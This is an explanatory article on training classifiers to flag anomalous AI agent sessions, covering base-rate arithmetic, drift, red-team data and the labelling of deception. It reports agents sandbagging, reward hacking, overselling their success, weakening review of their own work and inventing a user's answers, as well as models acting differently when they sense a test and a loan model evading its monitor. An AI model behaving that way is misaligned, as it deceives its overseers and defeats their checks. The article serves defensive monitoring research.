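# Detecting anomalous AI behaviour with classifiers trained on test and incident data

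## What the classifiers are and what data they learn from

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a file system, a browser or a database. The organisations that build and run agents keep records of what the agents do in tests before release, in everyday use and during incidents. A detector is a classifier that gives each record a suspicion score, so that people can review the few sessions that seem wrong instead of all of them. Some detectors learn what normal behaviour looks like and flag departures from it, which is anomaly detection in the strict sense. Others, called supervised classifiers, learn from examples that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

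The idea comes from computer security and predates AI agents by decades. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, starts its timeline in 1980, when James P. Anderson wrote in a report for a classified customer that audit records could reveal computer misuse. In 1985 the US Navy paid the research institute SRI to build a prototype that combined statistics with rules, and in 1986 Dorothy Denning published her model in what the field treats as its founding paper. Banks and telephone companies did much the same with their customers' accounts. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) describes a suspicion score that rises when a record is more unusual or looks more like past fraud. Investigators start with the highest scores because there are too many records to examine them all.

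### A document agent that opens new repositories

Suppose a team has an agent that reads the new documents in the team's shared folder every morning and posts a summary. After six months, the agent starts reading code repositories it has never used before.

The ordered record of that session is its trajectory. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write a trajectory as T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}, where I is the instruction and each step contains a written thought r, an action a and an observation o from the environment. In Tuesday's session, step 4 might contain a thought that the summary needs more context, a command to list a repository's files, and the resulting list.

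A detector turns this record into a score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary morning gets about 0.1 while the Tuesday session gets 0.9. If the team has set the threshold at 0.8, the Tuesday session raises an alert. By choosing the threshold, the team decides how readily the detector raises alerts.

To see how, suppose the company runs 1,000 such sessions in a month, and a patient reviewer who reads all of them finds that 20 were bad. The base rate is then 2%. Here is what two thresholds might give (the numbers are invented):

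| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad sessions flagged, of 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Acceptable sessions flagged, of 980 | 49 | 5 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 25% | 67% |

The true positive rate is the share of bad sessions that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable sessions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad. When it is low, the person reading the alerts sees mostly false alarms. Precision falls as bad sessions get rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same. Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate.

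AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the fraction of pairs of one bad and one acceptable session in which the bad one has the higher score. Here there are 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) also reports the false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate, because a single strict threshold makes it easier to compare strong detectors.

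Results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, show why both AUROC and the miss rate at a fixed false positive rate matter. In METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), the best monitors were general-purpose language models working from a written prompt. They reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking (exploiting a task in an unintended way to score well) and 0.91 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but at a 5% false positive rate they still missed between a tenth and a fifth of the bad runs.

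### Three ways to train a detector

A team with no examples of misbehaviour can train a detector on normal trajectories alone. In the standard definition, given in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020), an observation x is an anomaly if p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density under normal behaviour and τ is some small number. Nobody knows p⁺, so the detector estimates it from past data. A natural score is −log p⁺(x), which rises as x becomes less probable. The team can set a threshold on this score without any examples of misbehaviour, by picking the value that only 5% of its past sessions exceed. After six months of mornings spent in the shared folder, the estimated probability of reading the repository is near zero, so the Tuesday session gets a high score.

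*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives rules from normal runs instead of fitting an explicit density. In one example, a clinic agent looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description and then picks a department. If the agent picks the department first, the run fails a check on the order of tool calls. If it follows the right order but sends a patient with foot pain to ear, nose and throat, the run fails a second check, on whether its content is consistent.

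All of this assumes that the past sessions were normal, which usually nobody has checked. Ruff and colleagues model the training data as a mixture (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where η is the fraction of unnoticed anomalies. The larger η is, the more the learned boundary shifts to include them. If the document agent had been reading repositories every Friday since the spring, a detector trained on those months could well treat the habit as normal.

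A detector's performance also depends on how it represents a session. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes an attempt to turn each step of a trajectory into a vector, average the vectors and run standard outlier detectors on the result. F1 stayed below 0.70. In a session of forty steps, one strange step moves the average by only a fortieth of its distance from the average of the other steps. Averaging also discards the order of the steps, which is sometimes what makes a session anomalous. For example, an agent may routinely read a customer list or send an email, but not read the list and then send an email.

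A supervised classifier learns from sessions labelled as good or bad. It can learn the specific signs of a known problem, so it need not flag a session just for being unusual. But it needs correctly labelled examples of both classes, and Bolton and Hand point out that such a method only catches types of fraud that have occurred before. More generally, Ruff and colleagues argue that "not normal" is not a class with typical members, so known anomalies rarely represent future ones. A classifier trained on cases of deleted files and leaked passwords may not flag an agent that quietly reads repositories.

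Labelling runs also takes a lot of work. METR's contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 runs by hand for MALT. The dataset holds another 8,229 runs that METR did not review and presumes to be benign. METR expects about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong. Fraud departments have the same problem, because their databases list undetected fraud as legitimate payments.

The third approach adds artificial bad examples to the normal ones. In the version Hendrycks and colleagues call outlier exposure, the model trains on normal data alongside a large, varied set of other material, which it learns to treat as foreign. This is meant to help it detect kinds of outliers that were not in its training data, and in their experiments it often did. A classifier of newsgroup posts that trained with Wikipedia sentences as its outliers improved from an AUROC of 0.827 to 0.977 on other kinds of foreign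 text. But when they made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier memorised the noise and got no better at detecting new kinds of outliers. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) identifies very diverse normal data and very subtle anomalies as situations in which the method falls short. Both plausibly apply to agents, since one agent may do many kinds of legitimate work and a bad session may differ from a good one in a single tool call.

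For agents, Liu, Zhang and colleagues make bad trajectories by damaging good ones. They pick a step, usually in the middle, and replace its reasoning with a flawed thought, break its tool call, insert a pointless loop, or tamper with the agent's stopping conditions. A language model then writes the rest of the session as if the error had really happened. The errors don't need to be labelled by hand, because the program records which step it damaged. They produced 31,742 bad trajectories from 34,436 vetted good ones, and human reviewers of a 500-item sample agreed with the error category 96.2% of the time and with its location 94.5% of the time. This shows that the labels are accurate, but the test set can't show whether real agents go wrong in these ways, because its bad trajectories were made by the same procedure.

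Researchers can also instruct a model to misbehave. METR looked for natural sandbagging in its existing runs and found none, so it instructed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. The model's written reasoning kept mentioning the instruction, which would have made the sandbagging easy to detect. METR used a second model to remove those mentions, and applied the same edit to all the other reasoning traces so that detectors couldn't rely on signs of editing. METR still warns that many of the prompted examples are more obvious than a capable agent's sandbagging would need to be.

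### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Back to the document agent, and four sessions it might produce.

- On an ordinary morning it reads the shared folder and posts an accurate summary. This is normal and harmless, and nobody wants an alert.
- On the Tuesday it reads new repositories because a manager moved the design notes there and asked for them in the summary. This is unusual and harmless. The detector raises an alert, and somebody spends ten minutes finding out that nothing was wrong.
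- On the Tuesday it reads new repositories because a document in the folder contained hidden text, which directed it to look for passwords and send them to an outside address. This is unusual and harmful, and on the evidence of the repository access alone it gets the same score as the manager's request.
- On another ordinary morning two of the ten new files fail to open. The agent posts a summary that claims to cover all ten, and the team makes a decision on the strength of it. This is harmful, and apart from the false sentence it looks like every other morning.

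Pure anomaly detection misses the last case, especially when the agent does it often, because the detector learns frequent behaviour as normal.

There is decent evidence that such sessions occur. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a language model with a detailed rubric checked 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for agents that oversold their success or weakened the review of their work. In the public part of the data, it found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe weakening of review in 1.9%. These figures depend on the rubric and the judging model, though a second model argued against every severe verdict. In one session, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan, but the question tool was broken and returned empty answers to all sixteen questions. The agent made up an answer to each, wrote them into a file of the user's decisions and committed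 it. A detector based only on which tools a planning session normally calls would have found little unusual in this session.

Research on agents often groups harmful and harmless anomalies together. Liu, Zhang and colleagues count a trajectory as anomalous if a shorter one would have reached the same result, so about a third of their bad examples are merely wasteful. Liu, Ruan and colleagues distinguish a tool that mistakenly sends a patient with a cough to psychiatry from a tool whose output contains planted instructions, but either can produce an abnormal run. A high detection rate on such data therefore doesn't measure how often a classifier catches harm. Bolton and Hand earlier urged similar caution about fraud, because statistical analysis alone can seldom prove it, and they treated a high score as a reason to investigate.

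In its description of anomaly detection for AI systems, the Alan Turing Institute lists rare but valid behaviour as a source of false alarms. It also warns about behaviour that imitates normal patterns or shifts gradually. For example, if a team retrains its detector every month, an agent that adds one new repository a month might never trigger an alert.

### Where the records come from

Evaluations are the most convenient source, because the tester knows what the task was and what a proper solution looks like. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic analysis of 6,390 transcripts from evaluations whose transcripts often run to dozens of pages. METR's MALT dataset contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks. Test collections cannot supply the base rate of anomalous behaviour. METR found its naturally occurring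 cases partly by searching for suspicious words and implausibly high scores, and it states that their frequency in the dataset means little.

Red-team exercises, in which people attack an agent on purpose, produce bad trajectories on demand. Liu, Ruan and colleagues checked their detector on traces from one such exercise inside a technology company. Such data includes only the attacks the red team thought of.

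Incident records should be the most valuable source because they show what actually went wrong, but they are the hardest to get in usable form. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. An investigator would want a log of the prompts, the outside material the agent took in, its written reasoning and its actions. Public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions. They may record that an agent leaked data, but they don't hold the logs needed to train a classifier. Developers do hold logs, but often only for a limited time. When the paper was written, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let some customers arrange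 for nothing to be stored. As a result, there may be no log of an incident discovered in the third month.

Production logs, the records of ordinary use, are plentiful and realistic, but they are also private and almost entirely unlabelled. The lack of labels makes them a natural fit for a detector that learns from normal sessions. However, nobody has checked the logs for abnormal sessions, so the detector will learn to treat any they contain as normal.

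### What a detector receives as input

The narrowest input is the list of tool calls. Liu, Ruan and colleagues chose it because a gateway between the agent and its tools can record every call with its input and output, whereas the prompts and the reasoning may be confidential. This is enough for the Tuesday session, because the names of the repositories are in the log. To catch the false summary, the detector needs the full text, because the log shows that two files failed to open, but the agent's claim to have read them is in the text it posted.

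METR found that an agent's written reasoning was key to catching sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. Its explanation is that an exploit has to appear in the submitted code, while an agent that underperforms on purpose may leave no sign of it outside its reasoning. METR also suspects that some forms of sandbagging would not show in any transcript. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text, but using one requires access to those activations.

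The detector may also receive the trajectory while the session is still running. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built one that checks the record at fixed intervals and returns a verdict and the number of the first bad step, so the agent can return to the point before the error and try again. This only helps if the step is reversible. Rolling the document agent back to step 3 would undo a bad summary, but it would not recover a password that had already been leaked.

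## Why a good test score may not hold in deployment

Teams usually test a detector on labelled trajectories held out from training. The score holds in deployment only if the trajectories there resemble the held-out ones, and often they don't. Bad trajectories are far rarer in deployment than in a test set, and some will be of a kind nobody has recorded. Agents may also behave differently in deployment than under test. Some of the labels may be wrong too, which would make the score inaccurate even for the held-out trajectories.

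### Most alerts are false when bad sessions are rare

If b is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

Suppose a company's agents produce 20,000 trajectories a day, 1 in 10,000 of them is bad, and the detector has a true positive rate of 90%. On average, the detector flags 1.8 of the two bad trajectories each day, and any false alarms come from the other 19,998.

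| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 200 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 47% |

The 5% row is close to what METR measured for its monitors. Catching more of the bad sessions hardly improves precision. At a 1% false positive rate, even a detector that caught every bad session would have a precision of only 1%.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this arithmetic to a small computer installation. It assumed a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belonged to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still have 58%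 real alarms. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. The anomaly detectors with published results at the time had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, though a few other systems came close to the target.

It's less clear how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection and relied instead on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. By that standard, even the bottom row of the table fails. But a plant operator has other work to do, and a company can hire people to read alerts. At ten minutes each, 200 alerts a day take 33 hours to review, which would need four to five full-time reviewers. Twenty alerts take a little over three hours. A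 company that fears a leak of its customers' data might well pay for that.

Published scores often overstate how well a classifier will perform in deployment because the test set contains too high a proportion of bad examples. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-tested two well-known classifiers of malicious Android apps, and estimated that about 10% of apps in circulation were malicious. One of the classifiers, MaMaDroid, had a published F1 of up to 0.99, from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. When it was trained on a set that was 90% malware, its F1 was 0.96 on later apps with the same proportion of malware and 0.30 on later apps with the realistic 10%. The score fell because there were far more harmless apps for it to flag by mistake, not because it had become worse at telling the two kinds of app apart.

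One good reply to the base-rate argument is that some bad behaviour isn't rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling at a rate of 1.8%, and at that rate the detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of about 62%. The argument still applies fully to behaviour like deliberate sabotage or data theft, which is hopefully much rarer.

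Another way to raise precision is to add a second stage. The fast detector passes its 202 or so daily alerts to a slower one, perhaps a larger model with access to more of the record. If the second stage keeps 90% of the real cases and lets through 1% of the false alarms, people see 1.6 real cases and 2 false ones a day, and precision rises to 45%. This only works if the two stages make different mistakes. If the first detector wrongly flags a legitimate but strange session, the second is quite likely to flag it too. Precision is under 3% if the second stage lets through 30% of the false alarms.

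A detector's usefulness also depends on how often the same agent misbehaves. Axelsson conceded that an intruder who takes over somebody's account may leave many more traces than the model assumed. If an agent leaks data in ten sessions and the detector catches each leak with probability one half, the chance that it misses all ten is about 1 in 1,000, again assuming the misses are independent. A team that expects repeated misbehaviour can therefore set a strict threshold and accept a mediocre true positive rate. But if the agent leaks data the same way every time, the detector may well miss it every time.

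These calculations assume the false positive rate is known, but very low rates are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a team needs about 30,000 acceptable sessions without a single false alarm. It also needs correct labels. About 6% of the unreviewed labels in MALT are probably wrong, so a perfect detector would appear to have a false positive rate of about 6% on those transcripts. The team can fix this by reading the flagged transcripts before counting them as false alarms, which is much less work than reading everything.

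### Behaviour of a kind nobody has recorded

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why so few operators of real networks used machine learning to detect intrusions, although it worked well elsewhere. Their explanation was largely that machine learning is good at finding things that resemble its training examples. A spam filter trains on plenty of spam and ordinary mail, and new spam mostly resembles the old. An anomaly detector, however, is supposed to find attacks that resemble nothing in its data. The "closed world" is the assumption that the available examples cover everything that matters, so anything they don't mark as positive counts as negative. That assumption fails for networks, and also for AI agents with access to a shell and a browser.

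In an evaluation that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US military's research agency, several intrusion detectors caught most of the attacks in the categories they were built for. According to Axelsson, their detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks. Their false alarm rates stayed level, but Axelsson suspected this was only because the harmless background traffic was the same in training and testing. New harmless traffic might have set off more alarms.

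A team can't test a detector on behaviour nobody has seen, but it can withhold some known behaviour from training and treat that as new. *Uniform Calibration of Anomaly Detectors with Multiple Sub-Classes for Robust Performance* (Keevers, 2020), a report for Australia's Department of Defence, shows how to do this for detectors that learn only from normal data. It uses images of handwritten digits and treats each digit as one sub-class of normal.

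1. Fit a separate detector to each digit, using only images of that digit.
2. Set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 20% of its own digit.
3. Combine the detectors, so that an image counts as an anomaly only if every one of them flags it.
4. Remove the detector for one digit, say 7, and count how many 7s the remaining nine all flag.

In the better of two versions, the detectors were autoencoders, neural networks that compress an image and try to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error means that the image is unlike the training data. When each digit in turn was left out of training, the combined system flagged 91% of the 2s, 91% of the 8s, 24% of the 7s and 1% of the 1s. The average over the ten digits is 64%, which could seem acceptable even though the system missed almost all of the 1s. The worst case and the spread are therefore more useful results than the average.

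The detector for 7s flagged only 12% of 1s as anomalous, compared with 19% of real 7s. Keevers suspects that 1s are so simple that a network trained to reproduce the strokes of other digits can reproduce them too. For agents, the equivalent would be a short bad session made up of steps that legitimate sessions also contain, like reading a customer list and sending an email.

Keevers also tried the detectors on random noise, and they separated it from real digits almost perfectly. A test that used only noise would have made them look excellent. Bad trajectories made by programmatically damaging good ones raise the same concern, since a broken tool call may be much easier to spot than a well-formed call to the wrong place.

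The procedure applies fairly directly to agents. A team can leave out every session of one kind of work, such as database migrations, fit the detector to the rest and count how many migrations it flags. With a supervised classifier, the team would leave out a whole kind of misbehaviour, such as every case of leaked passwords, as experiments on transfer between domains do. Leaving out a random tenth of the leaks wouldn't be enough, because the classifier would still train on the rest.

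Holding out a sub-class during training tests a detector on something new to it, but the team already knew about that sub-class. Keevers says the real miss rate will depend on which anomalies turn up. The test has another gap when the held-out sub-class is normal work. A detector that flags 90% of unfamiliar migrations is sensitive to unfamiliar work, but a harmful session may look familiar. Holding out sub-classes can therefore reveal a blind spot but can't prove that there are none, though it is still much less misleading than a random split.

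### What 25 caught incidents can prove

Real incidents are better evidence than anything a team makes up, but there are few of them. Suppose a company has full records of 25 incidents and its detector flags all 25. If the true miss rate is m and the incidents are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − m)²⁵. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate that the result doesn't rule out is the one at which that chance is 5%:

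m = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11.3%

A detector that misses one incident in nine would still catch all 25 about one time in twenty. If the detector had missed one of the 25, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be about 18%. To get that bound down to 1%, the company would need to test the detector on 299 incidents, and the detector would have to catch them all.

The bound is optimistic because it assumes that the 25 known incidents are a random sample of those the company will face. The sample includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it leaves out the ones that are hard to notice. If an earlier version of the same detector found some of them, catching them again shows very little. Incidents also come in clusters. Suppose the 25 records come from three underlying faults, each of which produced about eight nearly identical sessions. The company has then in effect tested three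 cases, and the same formula with 3 in place of 25 gives a bound of 63%.

A team can make more positives through red-team attacks, deliberately damaged trajectories or replays of old incidents, but this lowers the upper bound on the miss rate only for the kinds of case the team has made. If the detector flags 3,000 out of 3,000 red-team attacks, the miss rate on attacks like those is probably below 0.1%, while the bound for real incidents is still 11%. How much the 3,000 attacks add to the evidence about real incidents depends on how closely they resemble them, and no formula can determine that.

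A team might instead look for misses directly, by reading a random sample of the sessions that the detector didn't flag. This works when bad behaviour is common, but it's close to hopeless when only 1 in 10,000 sessions is bad. With a 90% true positive rate, only about 1 in 100,000 of the unflagged sessions is bad, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them will almost certainly find nothing. Finding nothing in 1,000 rules out a bad share above 0.3%, but a company with 20,000 sessions a day could still be missing up to 60 bad ones daily. The team would do better to sample heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and lightly elsewhere, and then weight the results accordingly. That helps with near misses but does little for bad sessions that the detector scores as completely ordinary.

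The result of 25 out of 25 is still useful. The 11% is an upper bound, so the true miss rate could be zero, and even a detector that misses one incident in nine is far better than none. The small sample becomes a problem when a company uses the detector to justify removing another safeguard.

### Labels that depend on what the agent intended

Reviewers can often agree on what an agent did, such as whether it deleted a file. They find it much harder to agree on labels about intent, such as "deceptive" or "intentionally misaligned", and these are the cases that many safety researchers most want to catch. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that nobody yet has the examples needed to validate a detector of strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in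 someone else to bring about some outcome.

The same behaviour can come from a plan or from a reflex. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. A single video of the dog can't settle the question, but one way to find out is to see what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, a single transcript often can't show whether an AI's behaviour came from a plan or a reflex.

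Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have worked out how to hide what it was doing, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit because the training was so narrow, but they say it would take further investigation to tell. Labelling those summaries "deceptive" would be little more than a guess about how the model works.

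Researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a story, which makes the labels less reliable. In one example from MASK, a test of honesty in language models, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the US President whether documents are safe after a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, in a reply written as a scene that described posture and racing adrenaline. MASK counts this as dishonest, but the reply reads like fiction, and an actor who speaks a false line on stage isn't lying. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who had most likely written prompts like these, it very often answered that an AI safety researcher had, an answer it rarely gave for real users' prompts.

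A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. But after the MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop roleplaying nearly always brought back its real identity. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, in the practical sense that you can predict its behaviour by assuming it holds the new belief. Its claim to be Qwen would then be false but honest, and a dataset that marks any contradiction between a model's answers in two contexts as a lie would mislabel it.

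Red-teaming, the usual way to harden a detector, makes the problem worse. A red team looks for bad cases that the detector misses. Normally each one is a clear failure that the developers can fix, but here the search leads to sessions whose correct label nobody knows. Suppose the document agent writes in its reasoning that a repository probably holds passwords it could use later, and then opens it. Anyone would label that session as intentional misconduct. A red team trying to evade the detector will start by deleting the sentence about passwords. The session then shows only an agent opening a repository, perhaps by mistake. The detector doesn't flag it, and it's no longer clear that it should.

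An agent's written reasoning is currently the best source of labels. When an agent states that it means to mislead someone, the label is usually hard to dispute. Smith and colleagues accept such labels as sound for current models, which mostly can't carry out a complicated plan without writing it down. But any deception the agent doesn't write down gets labelled as honest. A detector that only picks up on written statements of intent to deceive would get a perfect score on these labels, and it would fail as soon as a model stopped writing such statements.

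"Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs" considers several ways around the problem and finds each incomplete. One is to detect known falsehoods instead of deception, but this still requires knowing what the model believes. Another is to train a false belief into a model, but someone then has to check that the belief took hold. The paper accepts that detectors trained on simple deception may also work on strategic deception, but argues that nobody can currently show this.

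For most companies the best approach is probably to label acts that two reviewers can check against the log, such as "the agent read a file outside its permissions" or "the agent reported a test as passed when it had failed". Smith and colleagues are open to this. They say a specified behaviour would be a useful target and much harder to fake, though it differs from strategic deception. They also think agents may be easier to judge than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. These labels don't distinguish a blunder from a plan. Somebody should review the session after an alert in either case, but the distinction matters afterwards, when the company has to decide whether to fix a tool description or take the model out of service.

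### Agents that recognise a test

A detector's test data may differ from deployment data because models have become good at telling when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models sorted 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into tests and real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. These results might reflect awareness of a test or only a response to how test prompts are formatted, which *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines in 37 open models. The distinction matters less for training a detector than it might seem, because the records will differ if the agent acts differently in tests for either reason.

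*EvalDetectBench* measures whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act on it. The most direct recent measurement of that behaviour comes from OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models on a safety test, which checks whether an agent respects warnings, and in similar situations from anonymised logs of Codex, the company's coding tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

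All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one would expect models that suspect a test to behave better. This is probably because they guessed wrong about what the test was for. Runs that correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for runs that took it for a test of resistance to malicious planted instructions, presumably because a model that takes a warning for a trick has a reason to ignore it. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the sample was only six models, all from one company.

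*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment on two Anthropic models in an environment built to tempt them into cheating. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). Fable 5.2 also cheated in hardly any of the other environments designed to tempt it, but it did exploit the flaws in an ordinary benchmark task. The work took a couple of days and tested only one added line, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a team that collected its examples of bad behaviour from such environments would have found few from Fable 5.2 and might have concluded that there was little to detect.

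Anthropic's figures suggest that the problem is growing, but they don't measure its size. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company had an investigator with access to the model's internals review audit transcripts, and a judge then scored each one. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the company says almost nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Since the OpenAI and Fable results point in opposite directions, assuming either would be risky. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was aware of being tested.

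Mentions of evaluations can also subtly skew a detector's training data. Suppose a team takes its bad examples from tests, where labels are available, and its good examples from production logs. Suppose also, in keeping with the OpenAI ranges, that 70% of the test runs and 10% of the production runs mention an evaluation. A classifier that flags every session that mentions an evaluation would have an AUROC of 0.80 without having learned anything about misbehaviour. In deployment, where good and bad sessions mention evaluations about equally often, it would do no better than chance. Teams can reduce this risk by taking good and bad examples from the same source and checking whether the score drops sharply when all talk of tests is removed from the transcripts.

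More realistic tests also help, up to a point. Researchers can build simulations from anonymised real conversations, but OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that a model can still notice inconsistencies in the simulated tool outputs. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can measure. They may also understand the company's monitoring better than researchers think, which would make gaps in it easier to exploit. Validating the detector on real sessions instead brings back the problems of rarity and missing labels.

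### Each new model changes what is normal

Even if tests matched real use perfectly at release, the match wouldn't last. Companies replace the model behind an agent every few months, and users give the agent new tasks. A new model may call more tools or write longer plans for the same task, and a detector trained on the old model's behaviour could repeatedly raise false alarms.

A change in the mix of work can raise the false alarm rate, even if the detector is unchanged and the agent does each job as before. In one of Keevers's illustrations, 97% of the normal data are of one kind and 3% are of another. A detector with a single threshold and a 5% false alarm rate may flag nearly all of the rare kind. For an agent, this could mean that the detector flags every repository audit and about 2% of document summaries. This may be tolerable while audits are only 3% of the work, but if they grow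 to 30%, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 31%.

Keevers proposes a separate detector, with its own threshold, for each kind of work. The detectors are combined as in the digit experiment, so a session raises an alert only if every detector flags it. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for every kind of work, whatever the mix. However, the combined detector may catch fewer real anomalies, since a bad summary can now pass as a normal audit.

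To measure how badly a detector ages, a team has to split its data by time. The common method is k-fold cross-validation: shuffle everything, cut it into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth and rotate. After a shuffle, the training set contains examples from the same period as every test example, and some from later. In malware research it will also contain close relatives of nearly every malicious app in the test set, whereas in real use new families keep appearing. Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test:

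- Every training example is older than every test example.
- Within each test period, the good and bad examples come from the same stretch of time. Otherwise a classifier can separate them by their age, for instance by noticing calls to a newer version of Android.
- The share of bad examples in the test set is close to the share in real use.

"TESSERACT: Eliminating Experimental Bias in Malware Classification across Space and Time" tested two well-known malware classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Under ten-fold cross-validation, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid had 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware made up 10% of the apps in both cases, so the drops were due to training on older apps and testing on newer ones.

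To compare how well classifiers last, Pendlebury and colleagues compute F1 for each month of the test period and take the area under that curve, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1. If f₁ to f_N are the monthly scores,

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (f_k + f_(k+1)) / 2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an overall score of 0.7. Over 24 months, a deep-learning classifier scored highest, at 0.64, although DREBIN had beaten it in the first few months. MaMaDroid, which had the highest score in the original papers, finished last. So a random split can lead a team to choose the wrong detector, as well as to be overconfident in the one it has.

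Agent data need the same treatment, and splitting by date alone may not be strict enough. In a dataset like MALT, which pools runs by many models on many tasks, a random split will often put runs by the same model on the same task in both the training and test sets. A stricter test is to train the detector on runs by all models up to some release and test it on runs by the next model, preferably on tasks that weren't in the training data. A company with several years of logs can repeat this for each past release and see how far the score usually falls.

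A team can't be sure that the next model release will behave like the earlier ones. If peralice's results are right, mentioning a benchmark had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, and anyone who expected the same of the model that followed would have been badly wrong. Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy, but the extended *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even regularly retrained malware classifiers may not perform consistently over time. A team that switches to a new model therefore needs labelled sessions from that model before it can report a classifier's score on it, and it will have very few in the first weeks.

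## Experiments with classifiers trained on labelled test runs

METR built its MALT dataset to test the language models it had started using to check its evaluations for cheating, because it had no runs with known answers. Other researchers have since trained detectors on labelled runs, or tuned them on transcripts that a language model made up. Their experiments show how well a detector for one kind of misbehaviour can work on another, but in most of the runs the agent misbehaved because somebody had told it to.

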